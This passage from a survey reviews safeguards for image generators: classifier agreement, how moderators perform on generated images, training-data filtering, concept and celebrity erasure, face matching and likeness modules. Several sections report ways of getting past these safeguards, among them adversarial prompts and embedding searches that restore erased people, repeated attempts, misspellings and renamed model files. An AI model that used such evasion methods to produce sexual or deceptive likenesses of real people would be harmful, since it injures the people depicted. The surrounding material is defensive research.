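where P is the share of cases in which annotators agree and P_c is the share expected by chance. Qu and colleagues labelled their images themselves and reached a kappa of 0.47. With two equally common labels, that would mean agreeing about 74% of the time when guessing would give 50%.

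How much people agree on whether an image is harmful depends heavily on the category. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, had eight people rate 1,500 generated images. Agreement (kappa) was about 0.85 for sexual content and violence and 0.80 for self-harm, but only 0.62 for stereotypes and 0.61 for hate speech. One image that divided the annotators showed a rally with UK flags, where the verdict depends on whether the scene implies hostility to some group. All eight annotators had a Greek cultural background, so a more varied panel might have agreed less.

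Classifiers disagree with one another too. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) compared the safety classifier LlavaGuard with three others on the same training images. The others agreed with LlavaGuard on 62% to 70% of the images, with kappas between 0.24 and 0.41. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the classifiers' policies, which a better classifier would not remove.

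Context is a further problem because the image often doesn't show it. A close-up of an open wound is appropriate in a surgical textbook but may break the rules of a children's app. The operator can write an exemption for medicine, but a generator can rarely verify that a user is a surgeon. News raises a similar problem. *PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts prompts about ballot boxes and protests in the same "political" category as hateful symbols, so a safeguard that suppressed the whole category would also suppress ordinary illustrations of an election. Qu and colleagues call it an open question whether unsafe content is still unsafe as a painting, but they followed the written policy and ignored the style.

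### Generated images and current moderators

Many classifiers were trained on photographs, and generated images differ from photographs in style and layout. Qu and colleagues found that, on sexual content, the F1 score of Stable Diffusion's built-in filter fell from 0.833 on real images to 0.727 on generated ones, and NudeNet's fell from 0.650 to 0.596. A classifier trained only on generated images scored higher on generated images (0.815) than on real ones (0.692).

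The mistakes often involved artistic renderings and grids of small pictures. To check whether these features caused the errors, Qu and colleagues took realistic sexual and violent images that the classifiers recognised, then redrew them as oil paintings or arranged them in grids. The classifiers generally missed more of them as the style grew stronger or the grid larger. Only 17 originals remained after the researchers discarded those whose content had changed, but the result matters for the nudity tests of Safe Denoiser and Safety-Guided Flow, which relied on NudeNet to detect nudity. A safeguard that made pictures look more like paintings could improve its score without removing the nudity.

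Image generators can also write offensive words on signs and clothing in their pictures. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Blanchard et al., 2026) tested detectors on such pictures from four generators. A detector built for harmful scenes caught 6% to 16% of them, and Stable Diffusion's filter caught 27% to 46%. Software that read the words and then classified them caught 50% to 91%, but a small misspelling could defeat it while people still understood the insult. Reading the words alone is also not enough, because "penetrating" is harmless in a picture about computer security but may be sexual in another.

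Giakoumoglou and colleagues used their human ratings to test three widely available moderators. Each cell of the table shows the percentage of harmful images that the moderator caught, followed by the percentage of its flags that were correct, both at a threshold of 0.5.

| Category | OpenAI moderation service | Amazon Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 30.4 / 98.2 | 70.7 / 64.7 | 20.1 / 10.0 |
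| Violence | 68.6 / 93.4 | 63.4 / 93.7 | 37.2 / 59.3 |
| Self-harm | 14.9 / 93.3 | 64.9 / 17.5 | 58.5 / 9.4 |
| Hate speech | 4.3 / 3.5 | 6.8 / 100.0 | 56.0 / 22.4 |
| Stereotypes | 8.2 / 5.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 31.7 / 9.9 |

OpenAI's low figure for self-harm is mostly due to the threshold. Given a random self-harm image and a random other image, the service scores the self-harm image higher about 95% of the time. Most self-harm images score below 0.5, however, so an operator who lowered the threshold would catch many more. For hate speech the corresponding figure is 49%, which is no better than chance, so changing the threshold would not help. But OpenAI's service and ShieldGemma have no category for hate in images, and the researchers had to use the highest score from any category. The result therefore reflects a gap in coverage more than a failure to detect hate speech. The researchers accessed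 Rekognition in August 2025, and newer versions may do better.

Hate was a weak point in the 2024 tests as well. Q16, the best classifier for it, missed 31% of hateful images and wrongly flagged 17% of harmless ones. GPT-4V missed only 14% but wrongly flagged 43%.

### Why most blocked outputs can be harmless

Even a very accurate classifier makes mostly wrong blocks when harmful outputs are rare. Let π be the share of outputs that are harmful, c the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. The share of blocked outputs that are really harmful is

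πc / (πc + (1 − π)f).

Suppose 0.1% of outputs are harmful, and a classifier blocks 95% of the harmful outputs and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 outputs, it blocks 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 blocked outputs, about 9%, are harmful.

Published accuracy figures can hide this problem because test sets contain far more harmful content than ordinary traffic. About a third of the images in the study by Giakoumoglou and colleagues were violent, which helps explain why 93.4% of OpenAI's flags for violence were correct. The study's figures imply that the service wrongly flagged about 2.5% of the non-violent images. If only one image in 1,000 were violent, the same error rates would make less than 3% of its flags correct. That estimate is probably too low, since most of the non-violent test images came from prompts asking for some other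 kind of harm.

Reducing false alarms tenfold, to 0.1%, would raise the share of correct blocks in the worked example from 9% to 49%. Adding a second classifier instead, as accurate as the original but with independent errors, would raise the share to about 90% if the operator blocked only what both flagged. But classifiers that learned from similar data tend to make similar mistakes. The acceptable share depends on the consequence of a flag. A user who loses a harmless picture can try again, but a flag that is correct one time in eleven should not be enough to close someone's account or report them to the police.

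### Known and new abuse imagery

Hash lists are useful against child sexual abuse imagery because offenders circulate the same files for years. Once a reviewer has confirmed an image, an organisation can add its hash to a shared list, and platforms can block later copies without anyone having to view them. False matches are rare, so the base-rate problem hardly arises. LAION-5B used such hashes and keyword matching to clean its training data.

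A newly generated image won't be on any hash list, so only a classifier can detect it. The classifier has to estimate a person's age and determine whether the content is sexual, and either result can be wrong. The law also restricts who may hold the examples a developer would need to train and test it. Because a false accusation is so serious, a person normally has to review what the classifier flags. Once a reviewer has confirmed an image, its hash can be added to the list so that further copies are blocked.

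### Filtering the training data

Even a perfect filter that removes a category of content from the training data may not stop a model from generating it, because models can combine things they learned separately. A model trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses, but none of both together, can draw an astronaut on a horse. In the same way, a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult sexual content can become capable of producing child abuse imagery, even if its training data contained none. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend removing depictions of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Google and Meta have pledged to follow their recommendations.

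In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested the removal of images of children from training data, using a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for the prohibited content. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the children in the data. If a billion-image dataset held 50 million pictures of children, that method would miss three million. The researchers then trained generators from scratch with and without filtering. Filtering made it harder to generate a child wearing glasses, but a user still needed at most 12 prompts to get one with high probability. Someone with access to the model's weights could undo the protection through further training, even if the filter had been perfect. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters give limited protection to closed models and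 none to open ones.

The filtered models also had trouble drawing playgrounds, and they struggled to draw young women when the prompt was "woman" or "mother". A likely reason is that the filter had mistaken young women for children and removed their pictures. An earlier team had removed every picture of a person from its training data, and its model could not generate people at all. That prevents the combination, but few users would want such a generator.

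Friedrich and colleagues measured the effect of filtering on a wider range of harms. They trained the same generator several times on about eight million images, varying only the share of images that LlavaGuard had flagged as unsafe. They gave each model 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 prompts that asked for harmful content. The table shows the percentage of generated images that were unsafe.

| Unsafe share of training data | Harmful prompts | Safe prompts |
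|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.2% (original data) | 22.8 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 28.2 | 1.0 |
| 9.6% | 29.2 | 0.5 |

The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs over all prompts when mixed into eight million images, and 26.2% when mixed into one million. Friedrich and colleagues fitted a curve to the overall rate q, where p is the unsafe percentage of the training data:

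q = 16.6 + 10.6 · p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16).

The curve is steepest at low values of p, so the content an imperfect filter misses accounts for a disproportionate share of the added risk. Removing half of the original 1.2% cuts the added risk by only about two-fifths.

Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality, but the overall rate of unsafe images was still 16.6%. Friedrich and colleagues attribute part of this to the language encoder, which was trained on separate, unfiltered data. Replacing it with the CLIP encoder gave 14.7%, and SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to treat unsafe prompts like safe ones, gave 9.6%. Some of the rest may come from combinations of harmless concepts. Some may come from unsafe images that the filter missed, since "0%" means only that LlavaGuard flagged nothing, and the other classifiers disagreed with it on about a third of the images. The exact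 rate is also uncertain, as the average ranged from 14.5% to 19.3% when the researchers repeated the training on filtered data with five random starting points.

Filtering most clearly reduced nudity and sexual content, while hate and self-harm showed no significant link to the share of unsafe training images. The reason may be that a model needs nude images in its training data to draw nudity well, but can build a hateful scene from ordinary people, flags and gestures. A comparison of models by Yuan and colleagues fits this pattern. Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose makers had filtered its training data, produced unsafe pictures for 45.7% of sexual prompts, against 71.2% for version 1.4. For violent prompts, its rate was slightly higher, at 33.8% against 30.0%. The two versions differ in other ways too, so filtering may not explain the whole change.

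The effects of filtering training data can last longer in language models than in image models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports on language models trained without text related to biological threats. The models resisted attempts to teach them this material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, and filtering did not reduce their general performance. The difference probably arises because specialised technical knowledge consists of many particular facts that a model cannot easily assemble from everyday text, whereas a forbidden picture may only require combining two familiar concepts.

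### Newer models and harmful captions

Friedrich and colleagues also tested successive open image models released between 2022 and 2026, and the newer ones tended to produce more unsafe pictures. Depictions of self-harm rose substantially, while nudity stayed fairly stable. The researchers suggest that most large developers filter nudity from their training data and focus less on other harms. Newer models also follow prompts more closely and produce more realistic pictures, which raises the measured rate even if their safeguards are no weaker. The researchers also took the model trained on filtered data and fine-tuned it on about 3,100 attractive pictures, none flagged as unsafe, and its rate of unsafe pictures rose from 16.6% to 25.3%.

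Human ratings collected by Giakoumoglou and colleagues show a similar difference between two generations of Stable Diffusion. When prompts asked for hate speech, SDXL (2023) produced it in 28% of pictures and Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) in 70%. The share rose from 22% to 58% for self-harm, but only from 32% to 36% for sexual content. Each figure is based on about 50 pictures.

The same study shows how much a generator's harmful output depends on the wording of the prompt. The researchers took captions from news photographs and had a language model rewrite them to ask for harmful content. With the original captions, at most 3.2% of the pictures from five generators contained any one kind of harm. When the rewritten captions asked for gore, 89.2% of the pictures showed violence. The corresponding rates were 47.6% for sexual content, 46.0% for hate speech, 43.6% for stereotypes and 34.5% for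 self-harm. These figures include pictures that the annotators rated as mild. Without those, the rate falls only to 85.2% for gore, but to 27.6% for hate speech.

Of the pictures generated from captions about self-harm, 71.9% contained violent imagery, about twice the share rated as self-harm. A violence detector would therefore catch some pictures that a self-harm detector misses, and a moderator that combines several categories may perform better than its weakest result in the table suggests.

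### Erasing a concept and damaging its neighbours

*Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) describes a version of concept erasure for generators that build a picture from a fixed codebook of visual pieces, each represented by a list of numbers. The program collects pairs of prompts that differ only in their harmful content, and averages the difference between the model's internal features for each pair:

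E = (1/n)·Σ_i (F_i^unsafe − F_i^safe).

Differences in background should largely cancel out, leaving whatever the harmful prompts have in common. The program extracts the main directions v_j from E and subtracts from every codebook entry w the part that lies along them:

w_new = w − λ·Σ_j (w·v_j)·v_j.

To cover several categories, the method combines their directions. If the directions for sex and violence overlap, the formula subtracts the shared part twice unless the program first makes the directions perpendicular.

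The formula also shows why erasing one concept harms neighbouring ones. Suppose the direction for violence is (1, 0) and the model represents "red" as (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with violence because blood is red. With λ = 1, erasing violence turns "red" into (0, 0.8). This removes everything "red" shared with violence, including information the model needs to generate a red coat.

*Safety Without Semantic Disruptions* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) shows this kind of damage in SafeCLIP, which was trained to avoid violence. A harmless prompt containing "red" produced a dog instead of the requested boy, and a prompt describing a chef slicing meat produced an image with neither the knife nor the meat. To measure the effect, Vice and colleagues had ChatGPT suggest harmless phrases close to each unsafe category, many of them figures of speech such as "burning desire". The editing methods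 they tested moved these phrases up to 32% closer to the region where text gives the generator no guidance. Most other concepts should be affected less, because the phrases were chosen for their closeness to the unsafe categories.

Friedrich and colleagues found that SafeCLIP gave nearly the same image quality as ordinary CLIP. Both findings can be true, because quality scores average over thousands of pictures and can hide serious damage to a few concepts. Kumar and colleagues adapted AURA, a method that dampens the parts of a model linked to toxic language, to stop image generators from writing offensive words in pictures. It garbled harmless words almost as much, raising their error score by 2.20, compared with 2.56 for offensive words.

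### Filters on prompts and pictures

The low rates for safe prompts and ordinary captions suggest that a prompt filter could prevent most harm if it recognised every harmful request. But it cannot help when the model adds nudity to an innocent request for a portrait. An output filter can catch such pictures, but only in the categories its developers had in mind. Stable Diffusion's output filter uses a list of 20 sensitive concepts, including "nude" and "porn". In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, it cut unsafe pictures from 71.2% to 15.7% on sexual prompts but only from 30.0% to 25.3% on violent ones.

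PromptGuard, the method of Yuan and colleagues, adds a learned embedding to the end of every prompt. For training, the researchers generated unsafe pictures and used an editing program to make a safer version of each. They then adjusted the embedding to minimise, in simplified form,

(1 − λ)·D_safe − λ·D_unsafe,

where D measures the model's error in denoising each version. A higher λ drives the model harder away from the unsafe picture. For sexual content, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.7 cut the unsafe share from 38.5% to 3.5%, but lowered the CLIP score on harmless prompts to 23.84, compared with 26.52 for the unprotected model.

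The researchers trained one embedding for each of four categories and tested each embedding on all four. The table shows the percentage of pictures that an automatic classifier labeled unsafe.

| Test prompts | No safeguard | Trained on sexual | Trained on violent | Trained on political | Trained on disturbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 71.2 | 12.0 | 21.5 | 41.2 | 51.8 |
| Violent | 30.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 | 25.3 | 22.2 |
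| Political | 36.2 | 33.2 | 30.3 | 12.5 | 35.2 |
| Disturbing | 19.5 | 11.8 | 11.5 | 14.8 | 11.0 |

Every embedding helped at least slightly in every category, but the amounts varied widely. The embedding for sexual content worked better on violence than the violence embedding did, and only the political embedding did much for political content. Some of these differences may come from tuning, because λ and the length of training differed between the four embeddings.

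Using all four embeddings together reduced the average to 5.8%, whereas the categories in Safe Latent Diffusion's keyword lists worked against one another. The combination also lowered the unsafe share on self-harm prompts, a category it was not trained for, from 44.5% to 14.5%. An embedding trained on self-harm alone reached only 23.5%, and all five embeddings together reached 10.3%. Yuan and colleagues ran no large human evaluation, so these results depend on what the automatic classifiers could recognise.

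On three sets of adversarial prompts, an average of 2.4% of pictures were unsafe with PromptGuard, compared with 60.5% without protection. But at least one set was a fixed public collection, and an attacker who could study PromptGuard might get more unsafe pictures through.

An attacker can also improve the odds by trying repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is 2.4%, 100 attempts give a 91% chance. The operator of a hosted service can limit an attacker's attempts by suspending accounts after repeated blocks.

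## Recognising a person and preventing their likeness

To protect a person, a safeguard has to establish whom an output shows. Courts have struggled with this even when a jury could look at the picture. Bariach and colleagues draw on those courts' decisions to propose defining a likeness as a visual depiction that "sufficiently identifies a person" and is likely to leave viewers uncertain whether it represents that person.

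### What counts as a likeness

In 1858, a French court ordered the seizure of unauthorised drawings that showed a famous actress on her deathbed. Later disputes were about which features make someone identifiable. In *Midler v. Ford*, a car advertisement used a singer who imitated Bette Midler. The US appeals court held that a voice is not a likeness, since a likeness is a visual image. Midler still won the appeal, because the court treated deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product as a separate wrong. Bariach and colleagues also leave voices out of their definition because a likeness is visual, but a safeguard for generated audio has to cover them.

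In *Brophy v. Almanzar*, a man sued the rapper Cardi B, claiming she had put his back tattoo on a model for an album cover. The model's face was hidden, so a face recogniser would have had nothing to compare. The court left it to the jury to decide whether people could identify the plaintiff, and in 2022 the jury found for Cardi B.

Other cases concern look-alikes. Ariana Grande sued the clothing company Forever 21 over a model with a similar face, outfit and hairstyle, and Kim Kardashian sued Gap over a look-alike in an advertisement. Israel's Supreme Court ruled on a coffee commercial in which a rival of Nespresso used an actor resembling George Clooney, who advertised for Nespresso. It held that a reasonable viewer would not mistake the actor for Clooney and that the commercial was meant to mock Nespresso. Bariach and colleagues conclude that a claim needs both a risk of confusion and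 an intent to confuse. Software can't observe intent, and if it compares faces, it will also flag the actor, who has an equal right to his own face.

The second half of the definition works better as a rule for look-alikes than when taken literally, since a flawless picture of Barack Obama leaves nobody uncertain about whom it shows. Under this rule, a picture counts as a likeness if viewers may take it for the person. They don't have to believe it is a real photograph, so an "AI-generated" label doesn't stop it from being a likeness.

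Bariach and colleagues sort the resulting harms into seven groups. The last column shows when each group mainly arises.

| Harm | Example | Arises with |
|---|---|---|
| Reputational | A humiliating scene costs someone a job | Distribution |
| Sexual | A sexual image of a real person | Generation and distribution |
| Child sexual abuse imagery | An abuse image made from a child's photograph | Generation and distribution |
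| Security | Blackmail, or a celebrity's face in a fraudulent advertisement | Distribution |
| Representational | A picture gives someone features or surroundings typical of another culture | Generation |
| Misinformation | A fake picture of a politician's arrest | Distribution |
| Illocutionary | Someone has to deny publicly an event that never happened | Distribution |

Most of the groups of harms arise only when a picture is distributed, so a platform can often act after the picture exists. Taking a picture down can't prevent the harms that arise when it is generated, and only the people who build or run the generator can do so. Some pictures are harmful only to viewers who know the background. For example, an image of police officers arresting Donald Trump is misleading mainly because he did face criminal charges. Bariach and colleagues suggest that the generator should watermark such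 pictures and the platform should tell viewers that they are synthetic.

### Names, faces and voices

Searching the prompt for a name is the least demanding way to recognise a person, since it takes almost no computation and requires no photographs. But users can describe someone without naming them, for instance by the role an actor is known for, and many people share a name.

A face recogniser finds the face in a picture and reports a match if the face's embedding is similar enough to that of a reference photograph. It can wrongly match two different people (a false match) or fail to match two pictures of the same person (a false non-match).

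Verification compares one face with one other, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. Search compares one face with everybody in a gallery, the set of people who have enrolled. Search is more prone to false matches because each comparison adds another chance of one. If the false-match rate is f and the gallery holds N people, a face that belongs to none of them produces N·f false matches on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ. The table uses a false-match rate of one in a million.

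| People in the gallery | Average false matches per face | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

With a million people enrolled, the software would wrongly link most pictures of unenrolled or invented people to somebody. Reducing the chance of a wrong link to 1% per picture would require a false-match rate of about one in 100 million. With a threshold that strict, the software would miss more real matches, especially in generated pictures, where a face may be small or stylised.

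In practice, face-matching errors are not independent. Relatives resemble each other, and when NIST tested face recognition software in 2019, it found that false-match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100. A generator that checks faces against a large gallery would therefore refuse harmless portraits of some groups far more often than others.

If a prompt names a person, the operator can verify the output against that person instead of searching the whole gallery. When a user asks for Taylor Swift, for example, the operator only has to compare the output with her, and one comparison almost never produces a false match. One comparison is also enough if a user uploads a photograph and claims to be the person in it, because the operator can ask for a live selfie and compare the two. If the user names nobody, the operator has to search the gallery.

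A gallery also can't identify anyone who isn't in it. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, needed to separate pictures of celebrities from those of other people. A classifier trained on a fixed set of celebrities got 68 of 100 hand-labelled images right. Google's Gemini model, used alone, often mistook ordinary people for celebrities. Adding a second Gemini agent to check the first one's answers raised accuracy to 88%. This is still far too low for blocking pictures automatically, and the task was easier than naming the person.

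Voice matching follows the same steps, with an embedding computed from a few seconds of speech. Noise, compression and short clips make it less reliable. If software wrongly matched 1% of pairs of different speakers, a gallery of only 1,000 voices would produce about ten false matches per clip. Different people can also sound alike. In May 2024, listeners thought a ChatGPT voice called Sky sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson. OpenAI said the voice belonged to another actress speaking naturally, but withdrew it.

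OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o describes a safeguard for speech that doesn't need a gallery of forbidden voices. The model may speak only in a few preset voices, and a classifier stops the output if the speech departs from the chosen one. Because the classifier compares the output only with that permitted voice, nobody else has to enrol. In OpenAI's internal tests, it caught every meaningful departure. An image generator can't easily copy this approach, because users expect it to draw an unlimited range of faces.

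Enrolment threatens privacy, mainly that of people who aren't public figures. An operator can collect reference pictures of a film star from the press. To recognise a schoolteacher, it has to obtain and keep biometric data about her, and she can't replace her face if the data leak. It also has to compute embeddings for everyone else in the pictures it checks, including bystanders who never enrolled. YouTube asks creators for an identity document and a video selfie before its likeness detection, which became available to many of them in October 2025, searches new uploads for their faces. A professional video maker may accept this, but someone who has kept her pictures off the internet probably won't.

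### Erasing celebrities from a model

If a model can no longer draw a person, the operator does not need a recogniser for that person. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026) describes CASE, a method that erases a celebrity from a model with a single change to the weights of the cross-attention layers, where information from the prompt enters the image being generated.

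Comparable methods use the prompt's embedding to work out what to delete, and this embedding stays the same throughout generation. CASE instead uses the output of the cross-attention layers, which also depends on the partly generated image. It generates images from six short prompts for the target celebrity and six for each person it should keep, and records this output during ten denoising steps. It then finds the main directions in the recordings for each group. In a separate test, a classifier based on such directions recognised about five times as many unfamiliar descriptions of the target as one based on prompt embeddings.

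Let P_F be the projection onto the target's directions and P_R the projection onto those of the people to keep. CASE multiplies the relevant weights by

E = I − P_F·(I − P_R),

where I leaves everything unchanged. The formula protects whatever lies in the directions to keep and removes part of the rest. Suppose the person to keep has the direction (1, 0) and the target has (0.6, 0.8). E leaves (1, 0) as it is and shrinks the target to (0.216, 0.288), or 36% of its original length. The remainder is the square of the overlap, 0.6. The more a celebrity has in common with the people on the list, the less of that celebrity the method removes.

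Moon and colleagues erased Emma Watson, Elon Musk and Taylor Swift from Stable Diffusion 1.5, one at a time, and used 10,000 test prompts for each. They compared CASE with several other methods, including MACE and UCE, which also change the model's weights, and AdaVD, which intervenes during generation. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a celebrity detector found the person named in the column heading.

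| Method | Target | Nine other celebrities | Target, adversarial prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 62.1 | 45.0 | 13.20 |
| MACE | 0.1 | 34.1 | 0.1 | 13.01 |
| UCE | 0.2 | 47.4 | 0.1 | 13.61 |
| AdaVD | 0.0 | 60.6 | 41.6 | 14.36 |
| CASE | 10.2 | 60.7 | 4.4 | 13.55 |

CASE has the best combined score, but the right choice depends on whose interests come first. It keeps the other nine celebrities almost intact, which is valuable to the operator. However, 10.2% of prompts still produce a recognisable picture of the target, which is a lot for a celebrity who has objected. If each prompt succeeded independently at that rate, ten prompts would give a 66% chance of at least one recognisable picture. MACE nearly eliminates the target but also loses almost half the pictures of other celebrities. AdaVD looks ideal with ordinary prompts but barely helps against adversarial ones.

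The nine other celebrities are the same people whose prompts CASE used to decide what to keep, so their scores show that the method can protect people on a list. The test doesn't measure what happens to someone who isn't on the list, such as an unknown woman who resembles Emma Watson.

Operators will receive requests from more than one person. Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, tested how erasure scales. Their method trains a small add-on for each person, which changes the model's internal signals mostly along that person's directions. A gate decides how strongly each add-on acts. It measures the share E of the signal that lies along those directions and computes

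gate = 1 / (1 + exp(−40·(E − τ))),

where τ is a threshold. If E is 0.05 above the threshold, the gate is 0.88, and if E is 0.05 below it, the gate is 0.12. Most of the add-on therefore stays inactive while the model draws somebody else. The table shows what happened as the number of erased celebrities grew.

| Celebrities erased | Erased people recognised (%) | Other celebrities recognised (%) | CLIP score |
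|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 90 | 90.1 | 26.73 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 88.7 | 25.78 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 86.9 | 24.11 |
| 50 | 3.3 | 83.0 | 22.86 |

Erasing fifty celebrities lowered recognition of the others by about seven percentage points and noticeably weakened the match between pictures and prompts. Nobody can safely extrapolate from this to thousands of people. Gong and colleagues report computing time that works out to about 11 minutes per erased person for one model. At that rate, erasing a million people would take almost 22 years on a single machine, and the developer would have to start again for the next model.

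Erasure can also be partly reversed. After Gong and colleagues erased a celebrity named Ariana from the model, adversarial prompts made it generate her likeness again in only 2% of cases, but a stronger attack that searches for input embeddings succeeded in 36%. Most competing erasure methods did worse.

*Unlearn in Context* (Pham, Truong and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this weakness to erasing people by name alone. Training a model to replace "Barack Obama" with a neutral alternative changes its response to that one prompt, but similar prompts, such as descriptions of what he is doing, may still produce his face. The training signal is also ambiguous because pictures of Obama tend to contain suits and American flags, and the model may unlearn those as well.

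Their solution adds the same context to both sides of each training pair. In simplified form, the loss is

‖ε_new(context + target) − ε_old(context + substitute)‖²,

where ε is the noise that the changed or original model predicts. For example, the developer trains the model to respond to "Henry Cavill waving" as it used to respond to "a man waving". The waving is the same on both sides, so the difference between them lies mostly in the identity.

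Pham and colleagues added this to five existing methods and erased ten celebrities at once. A vision-language model scored the results from 0 to 100 for resemblance. With the method ACE, the score for the erased people fell from 29.5 to 13.5, while the score for 15 subjects that the model should still draw fell only from 76.7 to 75.1. With ESD, the erased score fell from 11.8 to 5.5 and the preserved score rose from 31.7 to 46.2. With UCE, which already erased people most thoroughly, the erased score fell from 4.5 to 2.8, but the preserved score also fell, from 31.4 to 24.4. ACE preserved other subjects best but also left the most resemblance to the erased people, so better training pairs reduce the conflict between erasing some people and preserving other subjects but don't eliminate it.

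*Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) applies the same approach to video. Its method, CLEAR, leaves the video model's weights unchanged and alters the text encoder's output. A sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a dense signal into many separate features, finds the features that respond to prompts about a celebrity. CLEAR gives each feature a weight of 1 minus its relative activity on similar prompts without the celebrity. A feature with 80% of the maximum activity on those prompts gets a weight of 0.2, since it probably represents something general, such as a man in a suit. CLEAR then subtracts the weighted features at the layer where the celebrity is easiest to separate from everything else.

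Xie and colleagues tested CLEAR on Angela Merkel, Barack Obama, Donald Trump, Joe Biden and a person they list as Elizabeth. Average facial similarity fell from 0.496 to 0.015 in the video generator Wan2.2-5B, and from 0.464 to 0.180 in CogVideoX-2B, where Trump still scored 0.333. Merkel scored only 0.152 in Wan2.2-5B before erasure, so that model could hardly draw her to begin with. Xie and colleagues say CLEAR preserves the generation of other people, but they report no identity scores for people who look similar to those erased. UniForget's celebrity tests also lack such scores. Among these methods, only the image studies provide evidence on this, and only for other celebrities.

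### Uploaded photographs and fine-tuned modules

All these methods assume that the model learned the person's face in training. Bariach and colleagues call this "indexical sufficiency", meaning that the model has enough prior information to produce a particular person's likeness on request. They distinguish three situations. A closed generator may be able to draw a celebrity from a name alone, in which case erasure addresses the source of the problem. An open generator may be unable to draw someone until a user adds a module containing that person's face. In an image-to-image system, the user's photograph supplies the face, and the model only has to alter what surrounds it.

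Erasure fails in the second and third situations because the missing information comes from outside the model. CLEAR, for example, changes how the model processes the prompt, so a face supplied in a reference photograph bypasses the part that CLEAR altered. No form of erasure helps the schoolteacher, since the generator probably never learned her face.

The usual module is a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Instead of changing a large table of weights W, the user trains two thin tables, B and A, and adds their product:

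W_new = W + B·A.

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, so the module holds 16,000 numbers for that layer, or 1.6% as many. The file is small enough to share easily, and anyone with the base model can load it. If a developer has erased someone from W, a new B·A trained on photographs of that person can enable the model to generate their face again.

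*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) measured how common these modules were. By December 2024, the model-sharing site Civitai hosted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded almost 15 million times. Descriptions and tutorials suggested that about 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a good consumer graphics card were enough to make such a model. Of the 2,083 likeness models that the researchers labelled by hand, 96% depicted women. The tag was sometimes misleading, as one "celebrity" had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Download counts are a poor guide to how many pictures people made, since one copy can produce any number of them.

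Users also paid for likenesses. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) examined 4,847 paid requests on Civitai from October 2023 to January 2025. Of these, 323 were for a real person's likeness, 289 of them a woman's and 31 a man's. The site was supposed to display a notice on such requests explaining the rules and how the person could ask for removal. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the requests rated safe for work but only 58.3% of the others. In four cases, the requester claimed to be the person or that person's spouse, which nobody could verify.

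The model-sharing site Civitai banned all AI models of real people in May 2025. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, the company cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation. It deleted at least 50,000 models, but users had organised to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, from July 2025, reports that more than 5,000 had reappeared on Hugging Face. Uploaders gave them names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching for a celebrity's name returned nothing, but visitors to a separate website could look up which file was which.

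That website could identify the files by their SHA-256 hashes, and a platform could do the same. If hosts shared a list of hashes of banned likeness modules, each could refuse exact copies without examining any faces. The list would miss altered files and newly trained modules, but it would have caught files that users had only renamed.

Later studies suggest that the models spread rather than disappeared. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that sharing of such resources rose briefly on the message board 4chan about two months after Civitai's ban, which may mean that some sharing had moved there. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight model-sharing sites for models that openly advertise a prohibited use, with data up to May 2026. They found 935 for the likeness of real people. Sixteen of these targeted online creators, and their developers said they had trained them on the creators'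 social media posts. Of the prohibited models of all kinds, 12% had been banned on their original site but were still available through an archive that publishes no content rules.

The fall from 34,439 to 935 doesn't measure the effect of the ban, because the two studies counted different things. Hawkins and colleagues counted every model with a certain tag on one site. Wang and colleagues used a short list of keywords and kept only models that advertised a prohibited use, so they would have missed a module called "Test model".

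Modules may also matter less than they did. Cui and colleagues report that current tools need only one photograph, and that 55.8% of the sexual deepfakes they collected from a 4chan board depicted people who weren't celebrities. One public portrait now exposes a person as much as dozens used to. The operator of a hosted product can still inspect uploads, refuse certain edits to faces or verify that users are editing their own picture. For open models on private computers, the remaining safeguards are those applied by the sites that distribute modules and finished images. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts require evidence of consent before accepting a likeness model.

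### Names and facts in text models

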